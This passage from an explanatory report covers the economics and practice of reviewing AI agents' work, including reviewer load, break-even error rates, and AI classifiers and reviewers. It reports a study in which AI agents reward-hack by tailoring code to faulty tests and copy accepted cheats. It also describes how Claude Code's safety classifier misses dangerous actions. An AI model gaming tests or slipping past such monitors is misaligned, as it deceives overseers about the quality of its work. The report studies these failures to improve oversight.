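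The pattern is ambiguous. With all the tools, lines of code grew to 17.3 times the earlier level but files touched grew to only 3.9 times, so the largest drop in the growth multiple came before any reviewer was involved. Pull requests grew to 2.5 times, only slightly less than commits, at 2.8. The next large drop was to projects, at 1.5 times, and slow review is only one possible cause of it.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of them in their first three months did not. Faster review would not have helped if few people wanted the extra apps.

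### When one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens to reviewers, using records from inside a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

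After ten months, the company had nearly doubled its output per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount each reviewer had to read more than doubled.

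The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

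The number of pull requests with a written comment grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work got either a quick approval or no human review at all. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many larger changes just as carefully.

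AI reviewers covered much of the difference. The share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company seems to have suffered no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is a problem for the view that human review was preventing many errors. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, or much of the old human review may have been catching little. But reversals and quick fixes are crude measures that miss faults nobody notices for months, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and had many new code repositories, so an older business might have a harder time.

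### Too much work or poor drafts

Review may be slow because there is too much to review or because the agents' work needs too much correction. More reviewers or fewer outputs would remedy the first problem, and better instructions or a better agent would remedy the second.

At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests with an AI label took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more comments. Poor drafts would be expected to need more rounds of revision, but these did not, so the researchers conclude that the delay came from scarce review capacity.

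The 20% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. It compares pull requests from the same month, which faced the same shortage of reviewers. The measured time also began at the first human review, so it excluded each change's wait for someone to open it. Something about the AI-labelled changes, or how people handled them, must have made them slower. Reviewers may have found them harder to understand, or the people submitting them may have been slow to answer comments because they were busy with other agents.

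The company-wide figures are better evidence for the effect of volume. The load per reviewer doubled, the total time from first commit to merge increased, and careful review never returned to its earlier speed. Volume seems to have caused most of the pressure at this company, while AI-labelled changes added a smaller delay that had little to do with repeated corrections.

A firm can investigate its own delays by recording three things for each output: how long it waits for a first look, how many times the reviewer sends it back, and how long each round takes. A longer wait for the first look, with no more rounds than before, suggests that the reviewer has too many outputs to review. More rounds suggest poor drafts or unclear requests. If each round takes longer, the reviewer may be struggling to understand the change, or the operator may be taking too long to respond.

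Poor drafts also add to the volume, because every rejected output comes back for another review. To separate the effects of draft quality and volume, the invented firm could limit its agents to 150 outputs a day in randomly chosen weeks. Nine reviewers would then be busy for about 69% of their reading time instead of 93%. If waiting times fell sharply but the number of review rounds stayed the same, the main problem would be volume. If reviewers also caught more planted errors in the quieter weeks, the usual load would be above the firm's span of oversight, even if nobody had complained about it.

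### Setting a limit

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. The company had no such review targets, and its count of merged pull requests showed the gain in speed but not the decline in human review.

The simplest way to protect review time is to limit how many outputs the agents submit, as some teams at Anthropic do. To keep its nine reviewers busy for no more than 80% of their reading time, the invented firm would have to cap them at about 170 a day. To keep producing 200 at the same load, it would need 11 reviewers. The 80% is a matter of judgement, and a firm whose outputs can safely wait until the next day could go higher.

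If the firm won't hire two more people or hold back 30 outputs a day, reviewers will have to read faster or leave some outputs unread. Leaving some unread is better if the firm can tell which are least likely to cause expensive harm. Reviewers who read everything faster will check the gift card change as hurriedly as a corrected spelling mistake.

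## Working out when human review pays for itself

A firm can afford to leave an output unread if reading it would cost more than it is likely to save. At the invented firm, a review costs $22.50, which is 15 minutes of a reviewer's time at $90 an hour. It saves money only if the output contains a serious error and the reviewer catches it, so review pays for itself when

error rate × catch rate × loss per missed error > cost of a review

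Rearranging this gives the break-even error rate, below which review costs more than it saves:

break-even error rate = cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × loss per missed error)

| Catch rate | Loss per missed error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2,000 | 1.9% |
| 40% | $2,000 | 2.8% |
| 60% | $50,000 | 0.075% |

The first row shows the invented firm. Its agents make serious errors in 5% of outputs, so each review prevents an average of $60 in losses, and reviewing all 200 outputs leaves the firm $7,500 a day better off. If that rate were only 1%, each review would prevent an average of $12 in losses, and reviewing everything would cost the firm $2,100 a day more than it saved.

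If reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer, the error rate at which review breaks even rises while the actual error rate falls, so review can stop paying for itself sooner than the firm expects. But the loss per error usually matters most, because it varies so much. If a missed error costs $50,000, review still pays for itself when only one output in 1,300 contains an error.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

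The $22.50 covers only the first reading. If every output that reviewers send back needs a second full review, the average cost rises to about $25.30 and the break-even rate to 2.1%. Reviewers also damage some sound work, and if they spoil 1% of sound outputs at a cost of $500 each, the original break-even rate rises to 2.3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for deciding which fields of a document a person should check, and lists queueing delay and errors introduced by reviewers among the complications.

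Each review also delays the work behind it in the queue. If that delay costs the firm another $15 per review, the break-even rate rises to 3.1%. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect and predicts that reviewers will leave more drafts unchecked when their queues are congested. Skipping reviews when the queue is long can therefore be sensible, provided the firm has decided beforehand which ones to skip.

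The firm could also decide not to use the agent's work at all. With review, reviewers and missed errors cost it an average of $62.50 per output. If an output is worth less than that, the firm would do better without it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes the same point about readers of AI-written papers, who should trust a paper that is very likely to be right, ignore one that is very likely to be wrong, and check only those in between.

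Agents are most useful where checking takes much less time than doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, gives the example of a tool that extracts fields from documents, which can pay for itself even if someone reviews everything. In work that depends heavily on judgement, checking can take nearly as long as deciding. Review also limits how much time a faster model can save. OpenAI said that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times.

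### How long a review should take

The firm can also change how long it spends on each review. Lijo treats checking as a search in which a reviewer finds the same proportion of the remaining errors with every extra minute. The reviewer therefore catches the most errors early on, and should stop when another minute would cost more than it is likely to save.

If the firm's reviewers follow this pattern, they should spend about 23 minutes on each output at an error rate of 5%, 15 minutes at 3% and only three minutes at 1.5%. Below about 1.2%, they shouldn't check at all. This threshold is lower than 1.9% because a quick check can pay for itself at error rates too low to justify a 15-minute one.

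A reviewer who always chose the best length for each review would let through errors in about 1.2% of outputs whether the agent made errors in 5% or 2% of them, because the reviewer would spend less time checking the better agent's work. As Lijo points out, a better model then speeds up the work without reducing the errors that get through, until it is good enough to go unchecked.

The exact figures depend on how reviewers are assumed to search for errors. A reviewer who needs ten minutes to understand a change before noticing anything wrong will gain nothing from a three-minute check. In Lijo's main example, a missed error leads to ten hours of extra work. Someone who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Someone who underestimates the agent by the same factor loses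 only seven minutes. A firm that is unsure of its agent's error rate should therefore assume a high one.

### Reviewing by risk

The $2,000 loss per error is an average, and few errors cost exactly that. Suppose the firm's outputs fall into three tiers, each with the same error rate and the same cost of review:

| Type of output | Outputs a day | Loss per missed error | Break-even error rate | Daily gain from review at 5% errors | Daily gain at 1% errors |
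|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and customer accounts | 20 | $14,000 | 0.27% | $7,950 | $1,230 |
| Other features customers use | 80 | $1,250 | 3% | $1,200 | −$1,200 |
| Internal tools and drafts | 100 | $200 | 19% | −$1,650 | −$2,130 |

The average loss is still $2,000, and reviewing everything at a 5% error rate still gains the firm $7,500 a day. But reviewers spend 25 of their 50 hours a day on internal tools and drafts, where review loses money. Not reviewing that tier raises the gain to $9,150 a day. At a 1% error rate, reviewing everything loses money, but reviewing only payments and customer accounts gains $1,230 a day.

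The firm has to sort its outputs before anyone reads them carefully, and a tiered system is most likely to fail at this step. The refund fix began as a request to correct a one-cent discrepancy, so a firm that sorted work by the wording of the request might have put it in the bottom tier. Sorting by what the agent changed would have put it in the top tier, because the edited files calculate payments. Software can apply that rule, which fits Jarmak's recommendation that automated monitoring should direct people to the cases that need judgement while a named person keeps the final decision.

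The agent's confidence is a less reliable guide. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* notes that raising the confidence score required for acceptance does not necessarily reduce the risk among accepted outputs, because confidence may have little to do with how much an error would cost.

Automatic flags also miss whole types of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI system flagging cases for human review in the US food-assistance programme. Reviewing flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors, even when reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27, because it could find types of error the AI could not detect.

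### What a random sample misses

A firm that stops reviewing its bottom tier should still read a random sample of it to find out whether the agents are getting worse. Reading ten of the 100 internal outputs each day costs $225. With a catch rate of 60%, the reviewers will find only 6% of the tier's errors, so the sample helps the firm track its error rate but does little to stop errors from getting through.

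That information arrives slowly. Suppose an update to the agent doubles the tier's error rate from 5% to 10%. The reviewers would need roughly 20 working days to distinguish the change from chance. In that time they would find about 12 errors instead of six, and the unread outputs would contain about 180 serious errors.

Sampling works best for errors that an agent repeats. If it makes the same rounding mistake in one output out of ten, a reviewer will probably see an example within days, and the firm can search for the rest. Rare, expensive errors are much harder to find by sampling. An error in one of every 10,000 internal outputs would occur about every 100 working days but appear in the sample only once in four years, and the reviewer might then miss it.

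The firm also needs evidence before it stops reviewing a tier. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a threshold takes about 3 ÷ threshold audits with no errors. That is about 160 outputs for a break-even rate of 1.9% and 4,000 for 0.075%. The rule assumes that auditors find every error. If reviewers catch 60%, the firm would need about 270 clean reviews instead of 160.

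An agent with a true error rate of 1% is good enough to go unreviewed, but it would get through 160 audits without an error only about one time in five, assuming the audits catch every error. A larger sample that allows for a few errors would fail fewer good agents, but it would cost more.

### How many reviewers a firm needs

The amount of review work a firm has depends on three things:

reviewer hours = number of outputs × share reviewed × time per review

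If the invented firm produced 2,000 outputs a day instead of 200 but reviewed only a tenth of them, it would still need 50 hours of reading. This could happen under the tiers above at a 1% error rate, when only payments and customer accounts, a tenth of the work, would be worth reviewing. The firm would keep all nine reviewers, although 90% of its output would go unread.

The number of outputs is clearly rising, and the share that people review is falling. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, volume grew enough to outweigh the fall in share, and people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before.

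The trend in time per review is less clear. That company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers for 2.4 times as many reviews. If each reviewer spent the same number of hours on review as before, the time per pull request fell by more than a third, even though pull requests had grown longer. Better displays and automatic tests could also make careful reviews quicker. But once a firm stops reviewing its simplest outputs, the remaining reviews are likely to take longer on average. If a payment change needs 30 minutes instead of 15, the firm with 2,000 outputs would need 100 hours of review a day.

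The demand for reviewers could therefore rise for several years and then fall quickly. If the error rate for payments dropped below 0.27%, careful review would no longer pay even in the top tier, and only sampling would remain. In the model of costly checking in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), small changes in conditions can also abruptly change how much people delegate and check. Real firms would probably adjust more gradually, because they don't know their error rates precisely and their outputs don't fall neatly into three tiers.

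### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model of the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens when agents can do far more work than people can afford to check. Their model starts with two costs for every task. The first is

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

This falls as firms acquire more computing power and more data. The second is

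cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Feedback delay is the time it takes for the true result to become known. A compiler reports some coding errors within milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict a result without waiting for it, but experts also cost more to hire. If an expert with twice the experience earns three times as much, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

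A task is cheap to automate if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage, and affordable to verify if checking it costs less than the firm is willing to spend. Combining these two conditions gives four zones. Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 5 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 3 tasks |
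| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 1 task | Pure Tacit Zone: 1 task |

Here, 80% of all tasks are cheap to automate, 60% are affordable for people to verify, and 50% are both. The verifiable share is the 50% that are both. The measurability gap is the share that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify, or 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points.

The gap understates the risk in this example, because agents can cheaply do three of the ten tasks (30%) that nobody can afford to check. The subtraction offsets one of those three with the one task in the Human Artisan Zone, but being able to check a person's work on that task does not make an agent's work on the others safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as a summary measure. To know its exposure, a firm should count the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone directly.

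The model predicts this zone will grow. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, while verification becomes more expensive as juniors lose the practice that builds experience. Experts' corrections also become training data, which speeds up automation.

If a pricing error takes a year to show up, the loss from missing it will probably be larger, which makes review more worthwhile under the break-even formula. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the same delay makes verification more expensive, because they include the cost of being responsible for the outcome while waiting. This difference matters less if a reviewer can find the error by reading. If the error can't be detected until its effects appear, the reviewer's catch rate is close to zero, and review doesn't pay under either approach.

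### Why firms use work that nobody has checked

A firm may skip a worthwhile review because other people bear most of the loss from missed errors. Suppose each missed error still costs $2,000, but the invented firm pays only $500 and its customers pay the rest. The firm's break-even error rate rises to 7.5%, so reviewing work with a 5% error rate now loses it money. If it stopped, it would save $4,500 a day on reviewers and lose $3,000 a day to the six errors they would have caught, a net gain of $1,500. Its customers would lose another $9,000 a day.

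Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the unchecked work looks like ordinary output until it fails. They expect firms to spend more on verification if law or insurance makes them pay for more of the harm. Catalini also told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI* that competitive pressure makes firms unlikely to limit AI to helping people with their work.

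But leaving work unchecked isn't always a mistake. In the model, only verified agent labour adds to productive capacity, so an unverified output contributes nothing even if it is correct. That doesn't describe the invented firm's internal tools well. At a 1% error rate, 99 out of 100 are sound without review, and checking every tool would cost more than the errors it prevented. Unchecked work causes a market failure only when the firm doesn't pay for the resulting losses.

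### Whether checking has to take human time

The prediction that agents will outpace verification depends on verification remaining tied to human time. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, this is partly true by definition, because once a check can be measured, as a software test can, they count it as execution rather than human verification. However many checks are automated, the verification that remains is still human. Someone planning to hire reviewers needs to know how much will remain.

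Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, found many interesting ideas in the paper but wondered whether its economic theory was mostly for show, and whether AI had written some of it. The authors do thank four AI models for "scalable execution". How they wrote the paper doesn't determine whether it is right, but its equations are assumptions about how costs behave, not estimates from data.

In some fields, checking clearly doesn't depend on human time. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that reliable checks that are easy to run and that a model can't learn to fool exist only for things like mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. It counts human raters among the unreliable substitutes used elsewhere, so a check isn't trustworthy just because a person spends time on it.

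Automatic checking is also spreading to less formal work. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model investigate its own attempts at long professional tasks, such as reports and workbooks, and judge each claim against evidence. This takes computing time and delays the result, but doesn't take up a reviewer's time. Catalini and colleagues allow for AI checking, but assume that it greatly increases the harm from undetected errors because the agent and the checker share blind spots. Their conclusion that AI checking gives false confidence depends heavily on the size of that effect, which they don't measure.

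A more convincing reason to expect some human work to remain is that a test can only check what somebody has asked for. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) separates two problems in software. Written requirements may not match what people want, and a test environment may not match the real world. Human judgement is the main limit on solving the requirements problem. Solving the environment problem takes realistic trials, which can be slow and expensive even when they take little human time.

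Both problems appear in the refund case. The firm could run the new code on last year's refunds and compare the totals automatically, which would reveal that gift card amounts had changed. Someone in finance would still have to decide whether they should have changed. Once finance had written down its rule, software could apply it to every later change, so the amount of human work would depend on the number of new questions rather than the number of outputs.

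*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that routine work with reliable automatic checks will need hardly any additional human effort as the amount of work grows. For novel work, automatic checks reduce the effort per task, but people still have to specify what they want each time, because a check can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right one would be.

The assumption about human time is therefore reasonable when people are deciding what a firm wants, but doubtful when they are finding errors in work whose purpose is already clear. The invented firm spends most of its 50 hours a day finding errors.

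### Checking only the last step

A firm can also save review time by checking less often within a single piece of work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) analyses "AI chains", in which AI does several adjacent steps and a person checks only the last. If that step fails the check, the AI repeats the whole chain.

Suppose a task has four steps and the AI completes each correctly 95% of the time. It will get all four right in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of attempts. If the person checks only the final result and the AI redoes the whole task when it is wrong, getting a correct result takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23, checks. If the person checks every step and the AI repeats only the ones that fail, the average is 4 ÷ 0.95, or 4.21, checks. Chaining the steps, so that the person checks only the final result, therefore removes about 70% of the checks.

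The advantage disappears if the steps are unreliable or the chain is very long:

| Number of steps | Reliability of each step | Checks with one final check per attempt | Checks with a check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 1.23 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 20 | 95% | 2.8 | 21 |
| 100 | 95% | 169 | 105 |

These figures assume that failures are independent, that every check is perfect and that a final check costs no more than a check on one step. The last assumption favors chaining, because a person checking a finished report may have to work out where its data came from.

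Imperfect checks don't necessarily make chaining worse. If reviewers catch 60% of faults in both arrangements, about 8% of the accepted work in the four-step example is wrong either way. But faults from early steps may be hard to see at the end. If that lowers the final check's catch rate to 30%, about 14% of accepted work is wrong. A firm considering longer chains should plant errors in the early steps and check whether reviewers catch them in the finished output.

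Chaining can also take work away from people who do it better than the AI. If a person does a step in the middle of a chain, the firm needs another check before that step, so it may be cheaper to let the AI do the step slightly worse. Reviewers can therefore lose a checkpoint they are good at because the steps on either side no longer need human review.

Demirer and colleagues find patterns that fit this theory in data on occupations. Steps done by AI tend to be next to one another, and AI does less of the work in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to do them where it also does the neighbouring steps. But the researchers used GPT to put each occupation's tasks in order, so the results depend on how accurately it did so. The data show where people use AI, but not whether they check only the end of each chain.

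### The dispute over human judgement

Better AI might still make people more valuable by giving them more opportunities to use their judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) distinguish two kinds of judgement in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be improved, and payoff judgement is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is clear.

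In the simplest model, a worker keeps improving a product until they can't find another improvement. If the chance of finding one is γ each time, the expected number of improvements is γ ÷ (1 − γ). A worker with a 50% chance makes one improvement on average, and a worker with an 80% chance makes four. If each improvement is worth $100, the worker with better judgment produces $300 more value on average. A tool that doubles the value of each improvement widens that difference to $600.

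As tools improve, opportunity judgement therefore always becomes more valuable, while skill in carrying out the work becomes less valuable. Payoff judgement usually becomes more valuable too, unless the tool leads people to put in much less effort. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) concluded that better predictions would raise the value of some kinds of judgement and lower that of others. The 2025 paper adds that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because people would have to specify all their judgements in advance.

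Catalini and colleagues reply that this boundary will move. Agents can learn from records of human decisions and try out alternatives in simulations, so they will increasingly be able to find opportunities and choose actions themselves. The time to check their work remains scarce. A manager may be able to judge one agent's work but not the work of a hundred agents at once.

Catalini and colleagues' reply is persuasive about judgement, but it undermines their case for verification. If agents can learn to make good decisions from records of past decisions, they can also learn to check work from records of past reviews. Catalini and colleagues accept that experts' corrections will help to automate those experts' work, but they don't give a good reason why people should keep checking work for longer than they keep deciding what to do.

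Finding errors becomes less valuable as agents make fewer of them, unless the stakes rise. An hour spent checking payment changes prevents an average of $1,680 in losses at a 5% error rate but only $336 at 1%, though that is still well above a wage of $90. Noticing that nobody has decided how to round gift cards does not lose value in the same way, because a better agent will carry out a wrong policy as efficiently as the right one.

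## Handing review to other AI systems

Finding errors is the part of a reviewer's job that loses value as agents improve, and another AI system can do much of it without taking up a person's time. In the refund case, the firm could use one in three places. An automated check could judge the command that changes the live database, so the operator never gets an approval request. An AI reviewer could read the finished pull request. Or an AI system could sort the day's pull requests and send only the worrying ones to a person.

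### How Claude Code decides without asking

The best-documented automated check is the "auto mode" in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, where the default had been to ask the user to approve each action. Large organisations still had to opt in. In October the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

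According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead at once, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, an AI model whose only job is to allow or block actions.

The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers it again with step-by-step reasoning. It has to judge both what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development) and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies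 on their own machine.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick stage alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions drawn from real sessions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Part of this change comes from a higher threshold for blocking, but reasoning also makes the classifier better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. Its d′, a measure of that ability, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. The test had only 52 dangerous actions, so the 17% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

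In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The user would have known immediately that they had not meant that.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if the agent is running unattended. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 ordinary actions, so a session that reaches the limit probably involves an agent that keeps trying something forbidden or a user whose request was unclear. The user sees far fewer requests, and a larger share of them matter. This should suit human attention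 better, because people miss a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is common.

The coding tool Cursor has a similar check, which is on by default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's classifier can open files before deciding, because whether a script is safe to run may depend on what it contains. Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the results of the agent's actions to keep out hostile text from web pages. Putting both back made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped.

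Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in about 7% of conversations. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

### Harm in real use

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers took place in an artificial environment. Anthropic's evidence from real work is its comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was graded at least 7 out of 10, where 7 was something like deleting rows from a production database.

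These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual and seven automated sessions would then contain serious harm, and the advantage of auto mode would disappear. The flagging rates could just as easily differ in the other direction. Some users also keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual sessions look more dangerous.

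However, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. For the people running those sessions, switching to auto mode adds a check rather than replacing careful approval.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, reports that business users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Outside firms have tested the check by trying to get attacks past it. Anthropic strengthened it in response, but it still misses some attacks.

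Despite its headline figures, Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes infrastructure changes, and its engineers wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles customers, chosen by the company, who make similar exceptions for actions that are hard to undo. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health set the automated check never to approve messages to other people.

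### AI reviewers of finished work

AI review of finished code is already common, and not only at the company that He and colleagues studied. In a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review.

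For many of these organisations, the AI reviewer is an extra layer, since 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. But 58% said they understand a change's intent without understanding every detail. While 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags, this check corrects only false alarms, so it would not help if the AI reviewer passed the gift card change without comment.

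Some firms go further and use AI to decide which work people review. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of them all, and sent anything sensitive to a person over chat. CodeRabbit ships most of its low-risk changes without human review. Its chief executive told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area. If an engineer at the company ships risky changes without asking for review, people review all of that engineer's changes until the engineer's record improves.

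Suppose the invented firm gets an AI reviewer that flags 80% of serious errors and 10% of sound outputs. It would flag 27 of the day's 200 outputs, eight of them with serious errors. People could read those 27 in under seven hours, compared with 50 hours for all 200. If they recognise 60% of the eight errors, they would stop 4.8 a day, compared with six if they read everything. The firm would lose another $2,400 a day to errors but save about $3,900 in pay, a net saving of about $1,500 a day before the cost of the AI reviewer.

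People would have to confirm 75% of the correct flags to stop as many errors as before. That seems achievable, because the AI reviewer shows them where to look and almost a third of the items in their queue are now faulty, up from a twentieth. But they never see the two errors a day that the AI reviewer misses.

### Shared blind spots

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it checks. The two may be copies of one model, or different models that learned from much the same text, so a misconception in one is likely to appear in the other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game together, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. If one agent makes a bad decision, many others facing the same situation probably will too.

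Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been fewer than one. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. A firm that uses better models may therefore have fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

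The obvious remedy is to choose a reviewer from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. Applied to two reviewers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, their formula is

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

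where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, these correlations give:

| Miss rate of each reviewer | Correlation | Share missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 (independent) | 16% |
| 40% | 0.26 (different families) | 22% |
| 40% | 0.36 (same family) | 25% |
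| 30% | 0.36 (same family) | 17% |

Switching families gains the firm about two points, while lowering both miss rates to 30% gains it eight. Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing families. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs, and under a second method the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Those figures come from reading the models' internal activity on isolated claims, such as which of two numbers is larger, and reviewing a pull request is a very different task. Still, a firm should probably give more weight to an AI reviewer's accuracy than to who made it.

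Letting several AI reviewers confer can also hide an error. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that should have settled the choice were known only to individual agents. With most of the models tested, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of trials, although a single agent given all the facts almost always did. Groups using the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly in about 85% of trials. AI reviewers should therefore record their verdicts separately before they see one another's.

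Like extra human reviewers, extra AI reviewers can't correct a mistake in the ticket they all work from.

### Cheating that spreads past a reviewer

An AI reviewer can catch nearly every violation and still fail to contain reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer. The instructions forbade code tailored to the test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the test as faulty.

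Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents working in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In those teams the labels came from the faulty tests. In another experiment an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only one of 172 cheats, a catch rate of over 99% by the measure used for human reviewers. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one (34%) also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may learn from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating is acceptable, since every correct solution failed the faulty test and the cheat contained code that passed.

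When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after someone had accepted it, 82% cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The rate was 39% for fresh agents working only from the previous agent's notes. A firm could therefore start a new agent for each task and withhold the label "accepted" until the work has passed tests that the agents can't see. Vaid also proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

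Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on problems that no honest agent could pass, which are rare in ordinary work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Relying on that difference between models would be risky because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Agents that reported the fault also still needed somebody to read the report and correct the test.

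### What a machine can check

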